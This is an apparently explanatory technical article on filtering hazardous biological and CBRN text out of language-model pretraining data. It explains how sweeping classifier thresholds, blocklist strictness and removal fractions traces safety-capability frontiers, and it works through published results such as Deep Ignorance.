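# Tracing safety-capability frontiers by sweeping pretraining filter thresholds and removal fractions

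## What does one point on a filtering frontier represent?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. Developers feed the model hundreds of billions of tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjust its parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. Most of the text comes from the web, and some of it covers subjects that developers would rather keep out of the model, such as methods for making a virus spread more easily. Pretraining data filtering means finding and removing that text before training starts.

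No filter removes all the hazardous text and nothing else. Writing about dangerous viruses shares vocabulary, and often pages, with writing about vaccines and ordinary cell biology, so a filter strict enough to catch nearly all of the first will also remove some of the second. To measure how much useful capability is lost with the hazardous knowledge, researchers filter one corpus at several levels of strictness, train a new model on each version and plot each model's scores as a point. They call the knowledge they want to keep out the forget domain, and the knowledge and skills they want to preserve the retain domain. The part of the retain domain closest to the hazard (general biology, when the hazard is biological weapons) is the near domain, and damage tends to appear there first. The models with the best trade-offs between the forget and retain domains form the frontier.

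### Why filter before training

Instead of filtering, developers can train on everything and suppress dangerous capabilities later. They can teach the finished model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs with classifiers, or try unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) object that all of these methods leave the capability in the underlying model, where an adversary can bring it back with a carefully worded prompt or some fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). When anyone can download the model's weights, users run the model themselves and can also turn off the screening.

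Published work supports the objection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, while its filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on biothreat-related text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearning methods can struggle to eliminate harmful content without impairing other abilities. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) argues that unsafe patterns in general are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining.

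A point on the frontier measures the knowledge stored in a model's weights, not what the model could do with outside sources. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone placed it in the prompt, so a search tool may restore some of the capability that filtering removed.

### From corpus to point

Filtering starts with a classifier that reads the corpus and gives each document a hazard score, a number for how likely the document is to contain forget-domain content. Rathi and Radford also score individual tokens. Running a large model over a web-scale corpus costs too much, so developers use small classifiers or run a cheaper check first. O'Brien and colleagues, whose forget domain was biology relevant to biological weapons, began with a blocklist, a list of 6,178 terms whose presence flags a document. They ran it over about 410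 million documents, and about 8.4% contained two or more of the terms. One version of the pipeline removed those documents directly, while another had a small classifier review them first.

Next the developer chooses a setting for how strict the filter is and removes the text that fails it. A model trained on less text may be weaker for that reason alone, so the developer makes up for the removed text. Chen and colleagues drew on a larger initial pool until the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues used a little of the remaining text twice, so that each filtered model trained on 550 billion tokens. This total is the token budget, the number of tokens a model trains on regardless of how much the filter removes.

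Training then starts from scratch rather than from a model trained on the unfiltered corpus, because that model would already have the knowledge the filter is meant to remove.

The final step is evaluation, which produces two scores. For the forget domain, many researchers use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions cover knowledge close to weapons work without being dangerous in themselves. For the retain domain, a common choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice test over 57 academic subjects. Both offer four answers per question, so random guessing scores about 25%, but a model can score higher without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, and they built a harder version by dropping 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone.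 Rathi and Radford avoided weapons and used medicine as a stand-in for the forget domain, with biology as the near domain.

One point is therefore a pair of test scores from one model, trained once on one version of the corpus.

### What can be swept, and what it costs

Published sweeps have varied three kinds of setting. The first is the threshold, the hazard score above which the filter removes text; a lower threshold removes more. Chen and colleagues traced their curves this way. The second is the strictness of a blocklist, which a developer can adjust by changing its terms, changing how many of them flag a document, or adding or dropping a second check on flagged documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The third is the share of documents or tokens to remove, which then determines the threshold. Rathi and Radford used shares between 3% and 50% of tokens.

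A filter's strictness can be given as a score threshold or as the share of data removed. Removing the top 5% of documents means setting the threshold at the score where the top 5% begins, but there is no simple conversion between the two numbers. In the last stage of O'Brien and colleagues' training, a threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of documents, while a threshold of 0.5, nearly fifty times higher, still removed about 2%. The same threshold can also mean different things for different classifiers, so the share removed is easier to compare across filters, as long as it is clear whether it counts documents or tokens.

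Each new threshold in a pretraining filter sweep requires training a new model, because the threshold changes what the model learns from. Sweeping thresholds is much faster for a spam filter or a classifier that screens a chatbot's prompts. The scores for a set of labelled examples are already saved, so trying a new threshold only means recounting the errors, and a thousand thresholds take seconds.

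The bill is easy to work out. Training compute, in floating-point operations, is roughly a constant times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For O'Brien and colleagues' runs the constant was 8.32:

8.32 × 6.86 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations.

Each point took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The compute formula doesn't include the filter's setting, so a loose filter takes as much compute to test as a strict one. Building and running the filter added at most 0.83%. At this scale, a curve of ten points would occupy the whole cluster for about seven weeks. The team did all its pretraining under a $476,000 compute contract. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), team member Stella Biderman said such work is rare in public research because of the expense and time involved.

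Two settings that differ only in the last stage of training can save compute by sharing everything before it, which in this case would be 500 of the 550 billion tokens. Smaller models save more, but they can be too weak to show the effect of filtering. Rathi and Radford found that this was true of models below 1.8 billion parameters on medical question sets, so for their sweep, which used models of 521 million parameters, they relied on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text.

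### Four models, one of them dominated

A filter's precision is the fraction of the text it removes that belongs to the forget domain, and its recall is the fraction of all forget-domain text that it removes. On one of O'Brien and colleagues' test sets, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so it missed only 2% of the hazardous text, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless.

In an invented example, four models are trained from a corpus of 1,000 documents, 50 of them hazardous. Model A trains on the full corpus. Models B and D train on data filtered by the same classifier at two different thresholds, and model C trains on data filtered with a blocklist. Each filtered corpus is topped up to the same token budget.

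| Model | Filter | Documents removed | Hazardous among them | Precision | Recall | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| B | classifier, threshold 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 70% | 84% | 45% | 69% |
| C | blocklist | 100 | 38 | 38% | 76% | 48% | 66% |
| D | classifier, threshold 0.5 | 200 | 49 | 24.5% | 98% | 30% | 62% |

B's precision is 42/60 and its recall is 42/50; the other rows are calculated the same way. A lower forget score *f* and a higher retain score *r* are better. One model Pareto-dominates another if its *f* is no higher, its *r* is no lower, and at least one is strictly better. B dominates C because its forget score is lower (45 versus 48) and its retain score is higher (69 versus 66). A developer who cares about these two scores has no reason to pick C, however they weigh safety against usefulness.

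No other pair has one model that dominates the other. A keeps the most capability, D retains the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge, and B has less hazardous knowledge than A and more capability than D. The frontier consists of the models that no other tested model dominates, which here are A, B and D.

Comparing points along the frontier shows how much capability is lost as safety improves. Going from A to B lowers the forget score by 15 points and the retain score by 1. Going from B to D lowers the forget score by another 15 points and the retain score by 7. Whether the second step is worth taking depends on how bad the hazard is and who will use the model, which the frontier doesn't show. The frontier also depends on which models were tested. A fifth model with a forget score of 30 and a retain score of 65 would push D off the frontier, even though D itself would be unchanged.

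### The classifier's curve is a different curve

The precision and recall columns of that table take little compute to fill in. Once a classifier has scored a set of labelled documents, every threshold gives one pair of values, and together the pairs trace the classifier's precision-recall curve. The last two columns take much more compute because they require pretraining a language model, so it would be useful if the precision-recall curve could be used in their place.

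The evidence is mixed on whether a better classifier makes a better filter. Chen and colleagues ranked candidate classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on synthetic documents. A large prompted model came first at 0.96 and a small fine-tuned one second at 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check after the small one. The small classifier worked alone, but models trained on data filtered by both did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that their synthetic test documents differed too much from real pretraining text. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that better classifiers made more effective filters, at least within their own family of classifiers.

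Even a perfect classifier might give disappointing results, because it sorts text by subject. As Rathi and Radford note, some text makes a model better at medicine without containing medical knowledge, and some medical text teaches the model little. The classifier's curve is a sensible way to choose which filters to test, but testing them still requires training models on the filtered data.

### Holding the recipe fixed

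B beats C by three points on each score, but this is evidence for B's filter only if the two models are alike in everything else. If C had trained with a poorly chosen learning rate, or on a tenth fewer tokens, the gap might have nothing to do with the blocklist. Researchers therefore hold the architecture, optimiser, token budget and evaluations constant, so that only the data differ.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a large benchmark on this principle, though their purpose was to find data that makes models better. Researchers had been comparing datasets using models that also differed in architecture, compute or training settings, so it was often unclear whether the data or something else had made a model better. In DataComp-LM, a participant picks one of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and filters a pool of web text. A separate track allows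 outside data. Standard code then trains a model on the resulting dataset, and the model is evaluated on 53 tests. One run takes between 26 and 7,300 H100-hours, depending on the scale.

The pools come from a corpus of 240 trillion tokens. At every scale, the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the model will train on, so a filter can remove 98% of it and still fill the token budget without repeating text. O'Brien and colleagues had no such surplus, so their filtered models trained on some text twice.

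With the recipe fixed, Li and colleagues found that changing only the filtering model moved the MMLU scores of 7-billion-parameter models between 35% and 44%. Across ten curation methods, results at three smaller scales correlated with results at 6.9 billion parameters at 0.84, 0.96 and 0.98, rising with model size. This is encouraging for tracing a frontier with small models, but the correlations are for general ability, and forget scores may not correlate as well across scales.

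Later work has mostly extended the idea or tested its main weakness, the reliance on small training runs. *DataDecide* (2025), the closest successor, uses 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and several random seeds to measure how often results from small models identify the corpus that performs best at the largest size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) re-examines the same practice over 23 data recipes, using very low learning rates for the small runs. *Recycling the Web* (2025) adopts the DataComp-LM settings to test a new dataset. The 2026 benchmarks focus on automation. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) includes an image-text task in which an AI agent may choose only which subset of the data to keep, and *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) grades language models on how well they prepare training data for other models.

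This line of work evaluates data by the capability of the model trained on it. A benchmark for hazard filters needs a second test, where a lower score is better, and must keep both that test and the optimiser fixed.

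## How does moving a classifier threshold trace a curve?

Lowering a filter's threshold only adds to the set of documents it removes. Any document with a hazard score above 0.9 also scores above 0.5, so a filter set at 0.5 removes everything it would remove at 0.9, plus any documents that score between the two. In the invented example of the last section, B's filter removed 60 documents and D's removed those 60 plus another 140, of which only 7 were hazardous. The distance between B and D on a plot comes from what the model would have learned from those 140 documents and what it learned from the text that replaced them. If the classifier works, the highest-scoring documents are mostly hazardous, and each lower band of scores contains a larger proportion of ordinary science. One would therefore expect the first steps along a curve to reduce capability only a little and later steps to reduce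 it more.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, traced curves this way for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their brief August 2025 post covers every step from choosing a classifier to producing the finished curves.

### Choosing a classifier

They compared six ways of producing a hazard score.

| Method | What determines the hazard score | Model behind it |
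|---|---|---|
| Finetuned constitutional classifier | Further training on labelled harmful and harmless text | A small model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | A prompt asking for text that violates a "constitution", a written set of rules about CBRN content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Prompted classifier, version 2 | The same, with rules about a different aspect of CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
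| Holdout loss | How much better a model specialised in hazardous text predicts the document than an ordinary model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Words and word pairs, weighted by training on labelled text | A word-count classifier, orders of magnitude cheaper than the small model |
| Named entities | How densely names from a list of CBRN terms occur | None; the cheapest of the six |

Holdout loss relies on perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Chen and colleagues built a "canary" model specialised in hazardous text. They finetuned one version on such text and put examples in the prompt of another. If the canary's perplexity on a document is much lower than the ordinary model's, the document probably resembles the hazardous text.

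Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for ranking the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a "helpful-only" version of the same model produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The team later used questions from the same two benchmarks to evaluate the trained models. The classifier test may therefore have measured how well the classifiers recognised benchmark subjects more than how well they sorted web documents, where hazardous details can appear in a news story, a patent or a badly scanned thesis.

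The F1 scores given in the last section, 0.96 for the prompted classifier and 0.94 for the finetuned one, come from these synthetic documents. The team left named entities out of the ranking because its list covers only some of the hazards. The cheaper finetuned classifier scanned the whole corpus, and three filters went on to pretraining:

- the finetuned classifier alone;
- the finetuned classifier with named entities flagging documents in parallel;
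- the finetuned classifier followed by the prompted one as a second step.

Chen and colleagues also read a sample of the flagged documents and found that they contained the kind of information the filter was meant to remove. This is some evidence about precision but not about recall, because nobody read the documents the filter let through.

### Turning two models into one point

The team trained its models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on an equal number of unfiltered examples. Each evaluation then produced a score for the filtered model relative to its partner. For multiple-choice tests the formula was:

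score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. If the score did not subtract chance, a model that fell from 33.7% to the 25% expected from guessing would still score 25/33.7, or 0.74, though it had lost everything the test could detect.

Prose and code have no right answers to count, so Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on them. Lower perplexity is better, and they turned the ratio around so that higher scores would mean more capability, as they do for accuracy:

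score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

If filtering raises perplexity from 10 to 10.5, the ratio is 1.05 and the score is 0.95. Under both formulas, a higher score is better and 1 means no change, but a score of 0.95 represents different amounts of damage. On a multiple-choice test, the model has lost 5% of its accuracy above chance, while on prose its perplexity has risen by 5%. The perplexity score reaches zero when perplexity doubles and becomes negative if perplexity rises further.

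The headline result comes from one threshold, 0.939. At that setting, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4), and chance is 25%. The score is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67,

and the reduction is the other third: 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

"33%" and "2.9 percentage points" describe the same effect, because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Neither figure is misleading in itself, but a reader who sees only "33%" may picture a much larger drop. For a model with 70% accuracy, which is 45 points above chance, a 33% reduction would be 15 points, and a 2.9-point drop would be a reduction of only about 6%.

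The small denominator also makes the curve jumpy when the unfiltered model knows little about the forget domain. Each percentage point of accuracy moves the score by 0.11 when that model is 8.7 points above chance, compared with 0.02 when it is 45 points above. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models until they reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP, which left 25 points above chance for filtering to remove.

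### What the curves showed

Each curve plots usefulness on the horizontal axis and hazardous capability on the vertical axis, with one point per threshold. A model trained without filtering scores 1 on both. A good filter moves the point down while keeping it as far to the right as possible.

To compare the three filters, Chen and colleagues measured usefulness with the chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, because they had found that overly aggressive filtering did most of its damage in natural science. These subjects are closely related to CBRN weapons, and a general test would have diluted the loss with questions about law or history.

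Adding the list of named entities to the finetuned classifier changed the trade-off little and did not consistently improve it, perhaps because the classifier was already catching most documents that contained those names. With or without the list, the finetuned classifier did better than the combination of finetuned and prompted classifiers, which slightly raised accuracy on the hazardous questions.

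Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be too subtle to specify in a prompt, whereas finetuning lets a model learn it from labelled examples. Both explanations seem plausible and fit a difference of only 0.02 in F1 on an easy test, but neither quite explains a score above 1. A second step that reviews only flagged documents can keep some of them but can't catch new ones, so at worst the filter should remove nothing and score close to 1. The small excess could be due to chance, since one point of accuracy moves the score a lot, or to the text that replaced the removed documents.

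Two-step screening can be a sound approach. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for chatbot conversations, in which a classifier that uses little compute passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. The first classifier can raise more false alarms because the second will clear them. But this depends on the second classifier being more accurate on the text passed to it, and Chen and colleagues had tested theirs only on synthetic documents.

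They plotted only the finetuned classifier against five measures of usefulness: prose, code, MMLU, natural science and math. Filtering didn't appear to hurt the first four. This is compatible with the damage that aggressive filtering does to natural science if that damage begins at stricter settings than a developer would want to use. The math results were noisier. Filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others. If the filter had been removing text the model needed for math, the loss should have grown as the threshold fell, because each lower threshold removes everything the higher ones did. The uneven results look more like variation between training runs. At a threshold of 0.939, none of the five measures dropped significantly.

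### Why 0.939 means little for another classifier

O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, far below the default of 0.5 in most classification software. If hazard scores were probabilities, Chen and colleagues would have removed only text that was almost certainly hazardous, while O'Brien and colleagues would have removed any text with at least about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

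The second filter was far less drastic. In the last stage of training, its classifier reviewed only the 9.36% of documents that the blocklist had flagged, and the filter removed 4.96% of the corpus. So almost half of the flagged documents had no part that scored above 0.0105, even though they contained the vocabulary of biothreat research. The threshold was therefore near the middle of the flagged documents' scores, although it looks extremely strict.

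A score can serve as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) gives the condition as P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, where ŷ is the predicted label, y the true one and p̂ the classifier's confidence. When a calibrated classifier labels documents hazardous with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten of them are hazardous.

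Even a classifier that meets this condition on its training data will usually fail it on a web corpus, because hazardous documents are much rarer there. Suppose half the training documents are hazardous and the classifier gives a document a score of 0.9. Within the training set, the odds that the document is hazardous are 9 to 1. In a corpus where only 1% of documents are hazardous, harmless ones outnumber them 99 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of 9/108, or about 8%. If a third of the training documents had been hazardous, the same score would mean odds of 18 to 99, or about 15%. Rathi and Radford trained their classifiers on an even split of forget and retain tokens, while about 34% of the documents in O'Brien and colleagues' training set were positive. The same score from the two groups' classifiers would therefore correspond to different probabilities in a web corpus,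 even if both were perfectly calibrated on their own data.

How a filter combines scores also affects which documents it removes. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the filter flags the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold, so long documents have more chances to be flagged. If each chunk of a harmless document has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a ten-chunk document has a 9.6% chance of being removed. A classifier that gives the whole document one score doesn't have this effect.

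Some classifiers use a scale other than 0 to 1. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) trained a classifier on a language model's ratings to select medical text rather than remove it. It tried thresholds from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and got the best results at 2.5.

Classifiers can need different cutoffs even when the documents, the purpose and the scale are all the same. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares several quality classifiers on one set of French documents. The cutoff for the top tenth of documents was 0.045 for a classifier trained on French, 0.048 for one trained on Romance languages and 0.027 for one trained on Nordic languages. The Nordic classifier still separated good documents from bad, but it gave nearly all of them lower scores, so applying the French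 cutoff to it would have selected fewer than a tenth of the documents.

Astronomers faced the same difficulty in *Gaia Data Release 3* (2022), a catalogue that sorts 12.4 million variable sources into classes. They used several classifiers whose uncalibrated probabilities were "not directly comparable", so they replaced each probability with its normalised rank among that classifier's outputs and compared the ranks.

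### Using the share removed instead

Hazard filters can also rank documents, which lets researchers set the share removed directly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, rank documents by medical content and remove the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen fraction of the corpus's tokens, 20% in the main experiments. They describe the filter by this fraction, not by the raw score at which removal stops. Rathi and Radford likewise fixed the share of tokens for their sweeps, though for most of their other experiments they used the threshold with the highest F1 on labelled web text. Maximising F1 is a reasonable way to choose one threshold, but it doesn't help choose the others needed to trace a curve.

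A filter can remove different shares of documents and tokens. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses a filter that keeps text with high scores, so a higher threshold is stricter. Raising the threshold from 2.0 to 4.0 kept about 5% of the documents (1.0 million of 18.7 million) but about 8% of the tokens (2.66 billion of 31.60 billion), because the documents with the highest scores were longer than average. If hazardous documents are mostly long scientific papers, a filter that removes 5% of documents may remove well over 5% of tokens.

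The share removed also depends on the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents in the main pretraining data but 9.36% in the final stage, which contained more scientific text. The share is therefore most useful for comparing filters on the same corpus. Developers need the raw threshold to reuse a filter on new data, so it makes sense to publish both.

Chen and colleagues give the threshold for their headline result, 0.939, but not the share of documents or tokens that it removed. They describe the model only as medium-sized, without a parameter count. Another team could use the same threshold with a different classifier and remove ten times as much text or a tenth as much. Readers also can't tell whether the 33% reduction required removing a small or large part of the corpus, or compare the result with Rathi and Radford's sweep, where both the share removed and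 the model size are known.

### Spacing the thresholds

If a developer can train only five filtered models, evenly spaced thresholds waste most of the runs when scores cluster near 0 and 1, as they often do. For the French classifier above, nine-tenths of documents scored below 0.045, so every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would fall within the top tenth of documents.

The table shows an invented classifier with scores of this kind. The first two columns use evenly spaced thresholds, and the last two use thresholds chosen to remove set shares of the documents.

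| Evenly spaced threshold | Documents removed | Chosen share of documents | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 2.7% | 2% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 4% | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 8% | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 16% | 0.002 |

The even grid produces five nearly identical datasets, so the five models will probably fall at nearly the same point on the curve. The other grid takes the same compute and covers removals from 1% to 16%. It has no thresholds between 0.93 and 0.10, but few documents have scores in that range, so adding thresholds there would reveal little.

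Even spacing causes less trouble when scores are spread out. In the Romanian data, each half-point step removed a fairly even 6 to 9 billion tokens, although the first step removed 29% of the tokens and the last removed 71% of those that remained. The same problem arises with curves that need no training. TensorFlow's *Class AUC*, the documentation for a tool that estimates the area under a classifier's curve from a grid of thresholds, warns that the estimate may be poor when predictions peak around 0 or 1. Users can set the thresholds by hand to split the predictions more evenly. Adding more thresholds can also fix a poor grid in this case, and it takes almost no extra computation.

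Finding the right thresholds takes comparatively little compute. The developer scores a random sample of the corpus, sorts the scores and picks the score that the desired share of documents exceeds. With a sample of 100,000 documents, the standard error on a 1% share is about 0.03 percentage points. The sample has to come from the corpus because a labelled test set usually contains a much higher share of hazardous text. If the sweep measures shares in tokens rather than documents, the developer adds up document lengths, starting from the highest score, until they reach the desired share.

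Tied scores can prevent a threshold from separating the documents scored as most hazardous. Storing scores in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, causes such ties because it rounds everything above about 0.998 to exactly 1. Saving the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoids most of the problem, because 0.999 and 0.9999 become 6.9 and 9.2.

Doubling the share removed at each step, as in the table, puts more of the models at light removals, where a good classifier should be removing mostly hazardous text. The developer can also train the models at 1%, 4% and 16% first, then place the last two where the scores change most.

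## What do stricter and looser blocklists produce?

A blocklist has no threshold to lower, so a sweep has to vary its strictness another way. In *Deep Ignorance* (released August 2025, published at ICLR 2026), O'Brien and colleagues varied what happens to a document after the list flags it. They trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on unfiltered data and five on filtered data, each for 550 billion tokens. All five filters use the same blocklist, but in the looser ones a classifier can let flagged documents stay in the training data. A hazardous document that doesn't trigger the blocklist passes all five.

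### Building the blocklist

WMDP came with two collections of biology papers, 24,453 on topics relevant to biological weapons and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the weapons-related papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it for scientific keywords unlikely to appear in general text. They then asked the same model whether each keyword, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they kept a keyword only if weapons-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers. They chose this threshold by trying several values on held-out papers, and ended up with 6,178 terms.

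A ratio of 0.4 admits many ordinary terms, because a term can qualify even if it occurs mostly in general biology. A random sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "firefly luciferase" (an enzyme that biologists use to make cells glow), as well as the names of particular viruses. Two terms are enough to flag a document, though one sentence in the paper reads "more than two". The rule doesn't flag a news story that mentions coronaviruses once, but it probably flags a textbook page on how vaccines work.

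A stricter blocklist could admit terms at a lower ratio or flag documents that contain only one term. O'Brien and colleagues didn't pretrain models to test either change, so all the results below use the same ratio and the same number of terms needed to flag a document.

The blocklist terms and the WMDP questions come from the same collection of papers. The blocklist therefore targets the vocabulary of the test used to evaluate it, and forget scores might fall less on questions written from other sources.

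The classifier that reviews flagged documents is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model. The labelled papers are nearly all scientific articles, but hazardous information on the web can also appear in lectures, news stories or exam questions. The team therefore added about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and Llama 3.3 70B had labelled, and used a smaller Llama model to rewrite papers in other formats. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

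### Three filters and two stages of training

In the main training stage, the model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. In the second stage, called annealing, the team reset the learning rate and trained the model on another 50 billion tokens. Half of these were web text, and the rest were mainly scientific papers, instruction-following examples and Wikipedia. The team included more science than usual to raise the unfiltered model's forget score.

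The team applied one of three filters in each stage.

| Filter | A flagged document is removed if | Main-stage documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | always | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | its hazard score exceeds 0.0105 | between 0.94% and 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then loose classifier | its hazard score exceeds 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

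The range in the middle row is inferred from the fact that this filter can't remove more than the blocklist alone or less than the loose classifier. Across both stages, the blocklist alone removed about 43 million documents and the loosest filter removed about 5.7 million.

The paper's names for its two main models, "Strong Filter" and "Weak Filter", can mislead because both models trained on identical data for the first 500 billion tokens, ten-elevenths of their token budget. Both used the blocklist alone in that stage. In annealing, the Strong Filter model still used the blocklist alone, while the main Weak Filter model used the classifier to rescue documents that the blocklist had flagged. The names below give the main-stage filter first and the annealing filter second, so the Strong Filter is "blocklist–blocklist" and the Weak Filter is "blocklist–classifier". "Classifier" on its own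 means the version with a threshold of 0.0105.

### The scores

The paper's results table covers the unfiltered model and the four combinations of the two stricter filters. It omits the model with the 0.5 threshold, whose results O'Brien and colleagues mark as "Not Included" in their list of released models. That model's scores, in the last row here, come from *deep ignorance unfiltered*, a web page that EleutherAI, the non-profit behind much of the project, published alongside the unfiltered model.

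| Model | Forget average | Forget: multiple choice | Forget: cloze | Retain average | MMLU | LAMBADA | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 39.66 | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 | 44.92 | 47.08 | 76.44 | 55.75 |
| Blocklist–blocklist | 29.90 | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 | 43.21 | 47.29 | 75.73 | 55.90 |
| Blocklist–classifier | 30.38 | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 | 44.82 | 54.05 | 76.88 | 55.78 |
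| Classifier–classifier | 30.50 | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 | 43.91 | 51.81 | 78.35 | 55.41 |
| Classifier–blocklist | 30.97 | 36.75 | 25.19 | 56.22 | 43.16 | 48.86 | 77.20 | 55.67 |
| Loose classifier in both stages | 33.70 | 38.02 | 29.37 | 55.83 | 44.13 | 46.85 | 77.04 | 55.29 |

All figures are percentages. The two forget columns use questions from the biology part of WMDP in different answer formats, and random guessing scores 25% in both. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage.

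Every filter lowered the forget score, by 6 to 10 points on average. The four strictest settings differed from one another by at most 1.07 points, and the team trained each model only once.

### Which models are on the frontier?

The blocklist–classifier model beats four of the other five models on both averages. Its retain average of 57.88 is the highest in the table, and its forget average of 30.38 is the second lowest. The blocklist–blocklist model is also on the frontier because its forget average is 0.48 points lower, although its retain average is 2.35 points lower.

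The frontier therefore has two points, (29.90, 55.53) and (30.38, 57.88), and the unfiltered model isn't one of them. On these axes, a developer could filter out most of the measured hazardous knowledge and end up with a more capable model than the unfiltered one.

With MMLU as the retain score, the unfiltered model returns to the frontier. It scores 44.92 and the blocklist–classifier model scores 44.82, so no model dominates it any more. The other two frontier points stay where they were on the forget axis. The 0.1-point difference on this one benchmark determines whether filtering appears to reduce general knowledge, and it is too small to base a decision on. The blocklist–classifier model has probably lost little or no general knowledge that MMLU can measure.

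The blocklist–blocklist model has a clearer deficit on MMLU, at 1.71 points. Some loss is expected, since four of the benchmark's 57 subjects are virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology. If all subjects counted equally, those four would have to fall by about 24 points each to explain the whole deficit, and a model scoring in the mid-forties would then do no better on them than guessing. Either some of the loss is in other subjects or part of the gap is chance. O'Brien and colleagues also scored MMLU without the four subjects and report no apparent net loss of ability outside biology.

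### How much of the gain comes from LAMBADA?

The blocklist–classifier model's retain average is 1.83 points higher than the unfiltered model's. Its LAMBADA score is 6.97 points higher, which adds 1.74 points to the four-test average. The other three tests together add 0.09.

Without LAMBADA, the filtered model averages 59.16 and the unfiltered one 59.04, so the filtered model still dominates, but by only 0.12 points. The classifier–classifier model also joins the frontier, with an average of 59.22, because of its high PIQA score.

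The removed text was probably not lowering scores on LAMBADA, a reading test, because before annealing, after 500 billion tokens of training, both filtered models scored below the unfiltered one. EleutherAI reports 63.03% for the unfiltered model at that stage, compared with 60.82% for the model filtered with the blocklist and 60.57% for the one whose filter included the classifier.

Annealing, the last eleventh of training, then lowered every model's score, by 16 points for the unfiltered model but only 7 for the blocklist–classifier model. The filtered model finished with the higher score because of this smaller drop. The reason for the smaller drop is unclear, though the filtered model's annealing data also contained different replacement documents.

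LAMBADA scores also shifted for reasons unrelated to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues gave two of their finished models about 36 million tokens of extra training on multiple-choice questions, to check whether the models were familiar with the format. The extra training raised LAMBADA scores by 9.71 points for the unfiltered model and 7.63 for the filtered one. Their table for this experiment lists the unfiltered model's score before the extra training as 51.87%, not 47.08%. With that figure, the filtered model's lead shrinks from 6.97 points to 2.23.

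The pre-annealing scores also reverse the earlier comparison between axes:

| Before annealing | Forget average | MMLU | Retain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 37.16 | 42.80 | 60.24 |
| Blocklist | 29.47 | 43.46 | 60.02 |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 29.12 | 41.04 | 58.98 |

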